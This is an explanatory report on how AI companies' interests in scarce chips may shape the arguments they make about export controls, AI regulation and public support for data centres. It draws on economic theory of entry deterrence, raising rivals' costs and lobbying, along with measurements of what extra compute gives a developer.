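# How AI companies' commercial stake in chips shapes their arguments on national security and regulation

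## Chips, computing power and the policies in dispute

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) depend on specialised computer chips, and manufacturers cannot make enough of them to meet demand. The same companies advise governments on which countries may buy those chips, how to regulate AI models and how much support to give new data centres. They usually argue from national security, public safety or economic growth. But these policies also affect how many chips each company and its rivals can get, so critics suspect that commercial interest shapes the advice.

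### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic behind AI models. It carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies two main families. Graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's, handle many kinds of parallel calculation, while Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) suit a narrower range of work. People in the industry call a company's total available computing power its "compute".

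Developers use compute for training and for inference. In training, software runs through vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or for the company's own researchers. Training takes more compute than any other part of developing a model, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), but a developer may then run many copies of the model, and the compute used for inference adds up. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about equally between inference and research (including training), according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry.

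A developer short of chips must therefore choose between building its next model and serving customers of its current one. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

### Why few firms can make or buy the best chips

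The three main steps in making a chip are design, fabrication and packaging. Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer. Fabrication takes hundreds of operations to print layers of circuitry onto silicon wafers. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. In packaging, TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), output grows only as fast as the slowest part of this supply chain.

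Packaging was the main constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the main constraint later in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

A frontier AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, launched at $34,000. At that price, 100,000 of them cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Data centres are often measured by the power they draw, and one gigawatt of computing capacity costs an estimated $35 billion to $50 billion, mostly for hardware, according to heise online's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*. OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of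 2025.

Few companies can spend on that scale. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that to rise by 75% in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue.

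Chips also become outdated. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A company that is ahead in chips has to keep buying them to stay ahead, which gives it a lasting stake in who else is allowed to buy them.

### Who does what in the supply chain

Nvidia is a chip designer, which designs chips and sells the finished product. Its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. TSMC is a chip manufacturer. Microsoft is a cloud provider, which owns data centres and rents out computing power. OpenAI is a frontier developer, which builds the most capable models.

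Moonshot AI publishes open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. A successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in November, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) in People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. Releasing weights suits a company with too few chips of its own because, as Krywko points out, other organisations can then use their computing power to spread the model.

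Several companies hold more than one role, and Google holds most of them. It designs TPUs, trains the Gemini models, rents out compute and, by Epoch AI's estimate, owned more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that in 2026 it also began selling TPUs for use in customers' own data centres. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that Google's frontier AI research still gets chips first, followed by core products such as Search and YouTube and then cloud customers, according to the Taiwanese news report *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026).

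Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini, is one of those cloud customers. Its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* describes running its work on Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, with Amazon as its main cloud provider. Amazon thus both designs chips and provides cloud services. Meta and SpaceX also develop models. Meta owns a large fleet of chips, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

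A company can therefore use many chips while owning few. OpenAI owns very little hardware, yet Epoch AI's median estimate is that it was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 1.6 million used by Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The ranges overlap so much that the order could be the reverse. Both are "chip-rich", but their interests differ, because a company that only uses chips does better when rivals have fewer, while one that also sells or rents them out wants more customers, some of whom will be its rivals.

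### Three kinds of policy

Export controls require a government licence to sell or supply listed technology abroad. The United States has applied them broadly to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened them several times. The United States and several allies also control the machines and components used to make chips. Remote access is a harder case, because the foreign customer uses chips over a network and never imports them. An American developer with many chips could gain from strict controls, which hold back Chinese competitors and leave more of a scarce supply for domestic buyers. But it could lose foreign sales if it also sells chips or cloud services.

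The effect on supply is already visible. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory in 2024, until new American controls largely closed that market. Epoch AI found that four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of 2025. The controls explain only part of this change, because the four companies' own demand was also growing fast.

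Domestic rules on AI models require the companies that develop or deploy them to take steps such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting accidents or getting approval before a release. Several governments apply such requirements only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A developer with many chips could gain if smaller rivals are less able to afford the cost of compliance, but it could also lose because a compute threshold affects the largest training runs first.

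Public support for data centres includes grants, loans, tax relief, faster building permits, help with electricity connections and government investment in computing capacity. This support could help a developer that already has many chips expand faster and at lower cost, or it could reduce that developer's lead if it goes to competitors. The second outcome is a real possibility because governments already subsidise access to compute for users outside the big technology companies, as Sastry and colleagues note.

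It is therefore not always obvious whether a company stands to gain or lose from a policy. That depends on the policy's details and the company's mix of roles.

### Regulatory capture

Critics who think companies have bent policy to their own ends often call this "regulatory capture". *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the usual academic definition, which is that capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Under weak capture, the regulation still does more good than harm, though less good than it should, while under strong capture the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency.

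Carpenter and Moss also set a high standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest is, in terms that evidence could contradict; show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Proof that an industry benefits is far from enough, because the benefit might be a coincidence, an official's mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public. They cite the economist Roger Noll's observation that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find some. Nearly any decision about who may buy chips will likewise enrich somebody.

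Frank private documents do not prove regulatory capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railway regulator. Olney expected the regulator to satisfy the public's wish for supervision while supervising very little, and to come to share the railways' view. Generations of scholars have quoted his letter as proof of capture. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter contains a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and no evidence of what the regulator later did.

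In AI policy, commentators often use "regulatory capture" more narrowly, for large companies that welcome strict rules to shut out newcomers. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a case as capture when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, which can also mean rules that are too weak or no rules at all. They consider some industry influence desirable because regulators need the industry's expertise. Most of the AI policy experts they interviewed in early 2024 worried more about regulation being too weak than too strict.

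The two definitions differ in how they treat a company that persuades a government to adopt a harmful policy the company honestly believes to be good. Wei and colleagues' definition covers this case, but Carpenter and Moss's excludes it because they require the industry to knowingly push policy away from the public interest.

### Why an argument might match an interest

Executives at a developer with large chip contracts might argue that selling advanced chips to a hostile state would endanger national security. Restricting those sales would also weaken their foreign competitors. There are three ways to explain this match between their security argument and their commercial interest.

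A company's commercial interest may have produced its argument. This need not involve lying, because people are easily convinced by arguments that favour them. If so, the company's position should change when its business does. For example, a developer that starts selling chips abroad should start arguing for open trade.

It is also possible that the company's founders concluded years ago that compute would decide who leads in AI, and chose their business accordingly. Anyone who believes this has a reason to buy as many chips as possible, and a separate reason to want them kept from a hostile state. People with no chips to protect hold the same view. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* likens compute to oil because it is scarce, controllable and useful to both economies and armies. If this explanation is right, the belief should be older than the commercial stake, and the company should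 still hold it when it conflicts with its commercial interests.

The argument may also be right as well as profitable. A law requiring smoke alarms may save lives even though the companies that make them profit from it. Testing this possibility requires studying chips, armies and the effects of export controls, and the company's history is of little help.

These explanations can overlap. The first two concern where an argument came from and the third concerns whether it is true, so neither greed nor good faith determines whether a company's conclusion is correct. Motives may also differ within a company, as when founders believe an argument that lobbyists use only because it is useful.

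Rejecting a position because its author stands to gain from it is an error that philosophers call the circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within the legal limit. The owners want that result, but the studies may still be sound, and someone has to check the measurements to find out.

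According to *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, logic textbooks typically treat a speaker's motive as irrelevant to the merits of the position. That seems right where outsiders can check the premises. A developer may have selfish reasons for warning that smugglers carry chips into China, but others can investigate the smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute. The range is very wide, but not because of the developer's motives.

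Motive matters more when the public has only the speaker's word. If a company reports that its unreleased model has a dangerous ability, and nobody else has tested the model, the company's commercial stake is a good reason to ask for the data or an independent test, but it isn't evidence that the report is false.

Some of the companies' critics also have commercial interests at stake. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, particularly those from businesses that seem to benefit from making them. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

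## What economic theory predicts about chip stocks and lobbying

Since the 1970s, economists have modelled how a company can profit from its rivals' shortages and how it might get a government to help. These models predict what a company in a given position would ask for if it cared only about profit. They cannot establish what any AI company actually wants, and its behaviour may not match the predictions.

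### Buying capacity to keep a rival out

A company that has already paid for its chips has an advantage over one that is still deciding whether to buy. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms can deter newcomers by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it stands idle in the meantime. This works partly because spending on a data centre is harder to reverse than a price cut.

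In a simple example, one AI developer, the incumbent, sells a service at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total quantity on sale. Each unit of service needs one unit of chips, which costs 20. There are no other running costs, so the incumbent's whole cost is sunk once it has bought the chips. A rival entering the market would pay the same 20 per unit, plus a fixed 225 to train its first model.

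With no potential rival, the incumbent would buy 40 units, charge 60 and make a profit of 1,600. Suppose it buys 50 instead, and everyone is sure it will use them all. If a rival entered, its best choice would be to sell 15 units, which would bring the price down to 35. The rival would earn 15 on each unit, or 225 in total, which only just covers its fixed cost, so it has no reason to enter. The incumbent sells its 50 units at a price of 50 and earns 1,500. If it had let the rival in, it could have earned at most 800, by selling 40 units against the rival's 20 at a price of 40.

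Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, looked more closely at what the rival should expect after it enters. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, gives the following objection to Spence. Once the rival is selling 20 units, the incumbent has to decide how many of its 50 units to run. If it runs them all, the price falls to 30 and it takes in 1,500. If it runs only 40, the price is 40 and it takes in 1,600. It has paid for the chips either way, so it leaves ten idle. The rival can work this out beforehand, so it enters and earns 400 before its fixed cost and 175 after it. The incumbent ends up with 600, less than if it had never bought the extra ten.

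Capacity above 40 units therefore does not help deter a rival in this market, but the first 40 units can. If neither company had bought chips in advance, each would sell about 27 units and the rival would earn about 711 before its fixed cost. A rival with a fixed cost of 500, for example, would enter that market but would stay out if the incumbent already had 40 units. The incumbent would have bought those 40 units anyway. Early buying can therefore shut out a competitor unintentionally, so a large chip order is poor evidence that a company meant to do so.

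Later theorists found conditions in which idle capacity does deter entry. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2000) adds expected growth in demand to a model like Dixit's. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) combines the time needed to build with competition on price. Both conditions fit AI fairly well. A developer can also switch spare chips from serving customers to research, which may make its next model cheaper to run. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give cost reduction as a standard case in which a firm overinvests to deter entry.

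Incumbents in 38 chemical industries rarely built excess capacity to keep others out, and AI developers have been so short of chips that few can have many to leave idle. Dixit's more modest claim, that whoever buys first has an advantage, seems a better guide to this industry than Spence's claim that incumbents hold idle capacity to deter rivals.

### Who gains when exports stop

An export ban benefits home chip buyers at the sellers' expense. Suppose sellers can supply only 80 chips this year. Home buyers want 100 − P chips at a price of P, and foreign buyers want 60 − P. At a price of 40, home buyers take 60 chips, foreign buyers take the other 20, and the sellers' revenue is 3,200. If the government bans exports, sellers have to sell all 80 chips at home, which requires cutting the price to 20. Home buyers get a third more chips at half the price, while the sellers' revenue falls to 1,600.

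The result depends heavily on how the seller sets prices and whether supply can change. The table shows the same market under five assumptions.

| Assumption | Price before and after the ban | Chips for home buyers | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply fixed at 80, highest bidders served | 40 → 20 | 60 → 80 | 3,200 → 1,600 |
| Supply responds to price (two more chips for each extra unit of price) | 40 → 33 | 60 → 67 | 3,200 → 2,222 |
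| Makers can supply any number at a cost of 40 each | 40 → 40 | 60 → 60 | 3,200 → 2,400 |
| Supply fixed at 80, but a single seller can hold chips back | 40 → 50 | 60 → 50 | 3,200 → 2,500 |
| Supply fixed at 80, seller keeps the price at 20 and rations chips in proportion to orders | 20 → 20 | 53 → 80 | 1,600 → 1,600 |

If supply can grow freely, home buyers gain nothing from the ban, because without it makers would have produced enough chips for both home and foreign customers. Home buyers could even lose over time if a seller with less revenue builds fewer production lines.

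In the fourth row, home buyers lose straight away. A seller with no competitors earns the most by charging 40 when it can sell in both markets, because a higher price would drive away too many foreign customers. Once it has lost those customers, it earns more by charging home buyers 50 and leaving 30 chips unsold. Nvidia may have some of this power to set prices. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the leading GPU seller's gross margin at nearly 75% in 2024 and attributes its pricing power to bottlenecks in fabrication and to buyers who cannot wait. Nvidia probably wouldn't leave finished chips unsold, but it could order fewer.

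The last row describes a seller with more customers than it can supply. It charges less than they would pay, perhaps to keep their goodwill. A ban costs it nothing this year because domestic buyers take every chip at the same price. Its objection would have to be about future losses, for example the risk that foreign customers will switch to local suppliers and not come back.

For the next year or two, fixed supply seems the most realistic assumption. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one company does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and the memory shortage is likely to last through 2027. Developers therefore have most to gain from a ban while chips are scarce. If their support for export controls comes from their need for chips, it should weaken when the shortage ends.

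In the first row, home buyers gain 1,400 from the ban through the lower price and the extra chips, while the seller loses 1,600, so the home country is 200 worse off, excluding any effect on security. A home developer may have another reason to favour the ban, because the 20 chips that foreigners lose might have gone to its competitors.

### Making rivals' costs go up

A company can also gain by raising its competitors' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, because a competitor with higher costs cuts its output even if it stays in business. The strategy may also cost the company very little. Their examples of ways to do it include product standards and government regulation.

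Suppose a new AI law costs every developer $20 million a year in testing, legal advice and paperwork. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. A developer that takes in $50 million would spend 40% of its revenue and might have to close.

The large developer still has to pay $20 million itself. Salop and Scheffman's condition is that the strategy must raise the price the company can charge, at its existing output, by more than it raises its average cost. A fixed fee doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so small rivals that survive have no reason to raise their prices. The large developer can gain only from rivals that close or never start. If one small developer closed and all its customers moved to the large one, the large one would need a 40% profit margin on that $50 million to break even. Driving out one start-up is hardly worthwhile, but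 it might be worthwhile to drive out twenty, or one that would have grown into a serious competitor.

The economist Sam Peltzman argues that a rule can do good on balance and still weaken competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes his two examples. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can bear that expense far better than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market.

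A compute threshold reverses the example, because only the large developer pays, and its cost is $20 million. But Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold covers more companies as ordinary models grow, including some that may be unable to comply. A leading developer that wanted to hold back the companies behind it would therefore prefer a fixed threshold to one that rises with the technology.

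A company may be able to raise its rivals' costs by buying chips. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman describe "overbuying", in which a company buys more of a scarce input than it otherwise would in order to push up the price its rivals pay. In one of their examples, the company has no use for the input and still profits from buying it. They suggest testing whether the last unit cost more than it earned. This test would be hard to apply to AI developers because they buy chips for customers they expect to have in two or three years, so a developer that sincerely expected high demand would also seem to be overpaying.

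Overbuying chips to raise rivals' costs works best for a company that makes some of its own. If a developer makes 60% of its chips and the market price rises by $1,000, its average cost per chip rises by $400, while a rival that buys every chip pays $1,000 more for each. Google, which has its own TPUs, is better placed to do this than OpenAI, but some of the rivals it would hurt are also its customers.

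A cloud provider that develops its own models has subtler ways to favour them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an analysis of competition law, lists slower service for outside developers, delayed access to features, and software that steers users towards the provider's own models. A companion paper, *The Inference Bottleneck: A Formal Model of Vertical Foreclosure in AI Markets* (2026), works out when such tactics would be profitable. It assumes a single dominant provider, but there are three major ones, and the tactics are riskier when customers can switch. Still, such a company has a clear reason to oppose any law requiring it to treat outside developers equally.

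*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a market in which an established developer can keep a newcomer out either by charging a low fee or by making its own model less open. Only the second method lets the developer charge a monopoly price afterwards. Developers that keep their weights private therefore have a commercial reason to favour limits on open-weight models, whatever they think of the risks.

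### When developers would welcome a limit on themselves

In the cases so far, a company asks for regulation because it would hurt somebody else. Models of AI races suggest another selfish reason. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers that each divide their compute among customers, safety research and capability research. A developer that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each developer considers only its own share of that risk.

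Gan's model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three competing developers complete this period in 18 months. If a rule limited all three developers' research to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. If one developer slows down alone, the others slow down only partway.

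A developer that cared only about its own returns could therefore sincerely want a limit on everyone, itself included, and still refuse to slow down alone. In public this would sound much like an attempt to raise rivals' costs, since in both cases a large company asks to be regulated. But the details should differ, because a company trying to burden its rivals would want paperwork that large firms can easily afford, while one trying to escape a race would accept a cap on its own research.

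In September 2026, Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race.

These numbers depend on some bold assumptions. Gan takes the timing and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets how strongly developers respond to the prize so that they put half their compute into research. The model assumes that commercial rivalry drives developers, so it can't show that this is true of real ones. It also leaves customer revenue out of their final payoff. Gan estimates that the contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing, averaged over two methods of calculation. That share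 falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

Gan also assumes that a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace. Under that assumption, halving the share of compute that goes to research only moves arrival from 18 months to about 22. If real returns are similar, a moderate compute lead gives a developer only a moderate lead in time, and justifies less lobbying than the industry's spending suggests.

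*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose newest abilities stay hidden from rivals for a while. It finds that a longer delay makes breaking an agreement to go slowly more tempting, because the firm that breaks it can get further ahead before anyone responds. Developers that want a common limit therefore have a reason to support reporting requirements too.

Racing can also leave companies with more hardware than they can pay for. *The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, treats AI spending as a contest for a few dominant positions. It estimates investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times if demand responds less to price. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter warn that the five largest American technology firms risk bankruptcy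 unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. Companies in that position have a strong reason to ask for public money, tax relief or cheaper electricity.

But they should care who else receives it. In the entry example, 40 units of capacity kept out any rival with a fixed cost above 400. A government grant of 200 would let in a rival with a fixed cost of 500. An established developer would therefore prefer help that grows with the size of its own projects over grants for newcomers.

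### How an interest becomes a policy

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that regulation generally serves the industry it regulates. His explanation, which drew on the work of Mancur Olson according to ProMarket (2021), was that a few producers with a lot at stake can organise, lobby and pay for campaigns, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not bother. People have associated the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler ever since, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

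Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this reasoning to technology and expects the largest companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He concludes that legislators should rarely write new laws for new technologies. Stigler's theory is harder to apply to chips because the industry is divided. Nvidia and its largest customers are all rich, well organised and few in number, so the theory predicts that start-ups and the public will do badly, but not whether the chip sellers or the chip buyers will win.

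Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, offer a way to think about that contest. In their model, interest groups offer political contributions that depend on which trade policy the government chooses. The government then picks the policy that gives it the highest value of

G = C + aW

where C is the total of contributions, W is the welfare of the country's people, and *a* is how much the government cares about welfare compared with contributions.

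In the earlier example of an export ban, home buyers gain 1,400, so they would pay up to that much to get the ban. The seller would pay up to 1,600 to stop it. The country loses 200, but suppose it also gains security worth *S*. If both sides lobby, the government imposes the ban when 1,400 + *a*(*S* − 200) is greater than 1,600. For a government that values welfare and contributions equally (*a* = 1), the security benefit must exceed 400. If only the buyers lobby, that government imposes the ban even if it harms security, as long as the harm is less than 1,200.

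Contributions have less sway over a government that cares much more about welfare. With *a* = 50, the security benefit must exceed 204 if both sides lobby and 172 if only the buyers do, so contributions matter only in close cases. Real governments may be closer to this case, since estimates based on American trade protection in 1983 suggest that the government gave welfare many times more weight than contributions.

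But officials have to estimate S, often with help from the companies. With *a* = 50, a developer that persuades them that S is 300 when it is really 100 achieves far more than it could with money. Grossman and Helpman's formula leaves this out because it treats welfare as known. A critic of Stigler, writing in ProMarket for the fiftieth anniversary of his article, similarly objects that regulators' beliefs about whether a rule will have good consequences almost always matter. If so, the arguments companies make in public are a central part of their lobbying.

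*Protection for Sale* also treats each industry as a single lobby. The economist Bombardini modifies the model so that individual firms decide whether to lobby and how much to give. This version suits AI better because two developers of similar size can want opposite policies.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why people with moral motives and people with financial motives so often support the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, the bootleggers didn't have to argue for it publicly.

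In the chip debate, an analyst who fears a Chinese military advantage and owns no chips is a Baptist. A developer may be a bootlegger, a Baptist or both, and the best way to tell is to look at the details of the law it wants. Bootleggers wanted a ban on selling liquor but not on drinking it. Similarly, a cloud provider might support a ban on selling chips to China but oppose limits on renting them to Chinese customers over a network. Somebody worried only about what China could do with the chips would want both restrictions.

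### What each kind of company should want

For some companies, the models' predictions conflict. A developer that buys all its chips from Nvidia would gain from an export ban, but lobbying for one would mean asking the government to hurt its own supplier. Nvidia can choose whom to serve first when it has more orders than chips, so the developer might prefer to keep quiet. A developer that also uses Google's or Amazon's chips has less to fear from supporting a ban.

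A developer with many users in Asia or the Gulf may also want data centres near them, and strict export controls could delay the chips for those sites. It might support a ban on sales to China but oppose requiring licences for sales to other countries.

A small developer would like cheaper chips, but it may also build its products on Chinese open-weight models, which would improve more slowly if Chinese developers had fewer chips.

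More companies may end up with mixed interests. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds economies of scale in AI that may concentrate the market, despite fierce competition between the leading developers. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their work, predicts that developers will have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data. A developer that starts selling chips becomes both the buyer and the seller in the export example, so its position should depend on which business earns more.

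The table gives the position that profit alone would predict for each role.

| Role | Ban on chip exports | Limits on foreign remote access | Costly rules for AI models | Public support for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Against, but less strongly while home buyers would take every chip at the same price | Against, because overseas data centres buy its chips | Unclear; against if they reduce demand for chips | For |
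| Chip manufacturer | Against if it has spare capacity; otherwise little at stake | Same as for an export ban | Little at stake | For |
| Cloud provider | Unclear; cheaper chips and more renters, but harder to build abroad | Against | Unclear; depends on whether cloud providers must also comply | For |
| Developer with many chips and none to sell | For, unless it depends on the seller or needs data centres abroad | For, if foreign rivals rely on rented chips | Unclear; for fixed costs that burden smaller rivals, against limits on the largest models unless they end a costly race | For its own projects, against grants to newcomers |
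| Developer with few chips | Unclear; cheaper chips, but weaker foreign open-weight models to build on | Unclear, for the same reason | Against, unless exempt | For, especially public computing capacity |
| Company that sells chips, rents them out and develops models | Unclear; depends on which business earns more | Unclear; loses renters but holds back rival developers | Unclear, as for a developer with many chips | For, especially at its own sites |

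## Measurements of what more chips give a developer

A developer with plenty of chips can train larger models, run more experiments, let a model work longer on each question, serve more customers and use more AI agents for its own research. Researchers have measured some of these benefits well and others only roughly. How long the benefits last matters as much as their size, because a company whose lead fades quickly has more reason to want rules that slow its rivals.

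### Larger training runs

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its "loss" is a score for how badly it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that a short formula predicted their loss fairly well:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss.
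- N is the number of parameters, another name for the model's weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly.
- A and a determine how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for having too little text.

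Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the compute is enough to train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text.

Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.937. With ten times the compute, the last two terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.865. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token then rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Another tenfold increase in compute would raise it to 16.3%. If the first run cost $100 million, the first improvement would cost another $900 million and the second another $9 billion.

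*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original charts and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. With the paper's own estimates, ten times the compute lowers Chinchilla's loss by about 0.053 instead of 0.072. The formula also covers only the cost of training. Running a large model for hundreds of millions of users costs far more than running a small one, so many developers now train smaller models on much more text than is optimal under the formula.

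A bigger change came in September 2024 with OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The formula describes text prediction and leaves out the extra training these models get and the time they spend thinking. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

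Lower loss does not necessarily bring a larger market share. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a customer may care only about tax advice or Python code. Customers also care about price, speed and whether the model already comes with their office software. The value of a small improvement also depends on the market. A slight lead could win most of the sales if everybody buys the best model, but almost none if several models are good enough.

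Users have rated the leading models similarly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another. With the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. The report predicts that companies will compete more on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

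### More experiments and AI-assisted research

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other research rather than on final training runs, and sees the same pattern at other developers. With more chips, researchers can test more ideas, or test them at a larger scale, where results better predict what will work in the finished model.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers who were asked to imagine advanced AI speeding up their field. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main limit on faster progress. If they are right, chips will become more valuable as AI takes over more research work, because developers will have more ideas than they have chips to test. But these are researchers' expectations about a scenario that nobody has measured.

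OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much AI its own staff use. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at about $23,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* gives the recent growth rate in its title. Use cannot keep growing that fast for long without many more chips.

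List prices overstate what OpenAI spends, since it pays only for the computing. But when chips are scarce, list prices are a fair guide to the revenue it gives up, because it could have used the same chips to serve paying customers. A start-up that wanted to give its researchers as much help would have to pay the full list price.

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, and that the success rates exclude cases with an uncertain outcome.

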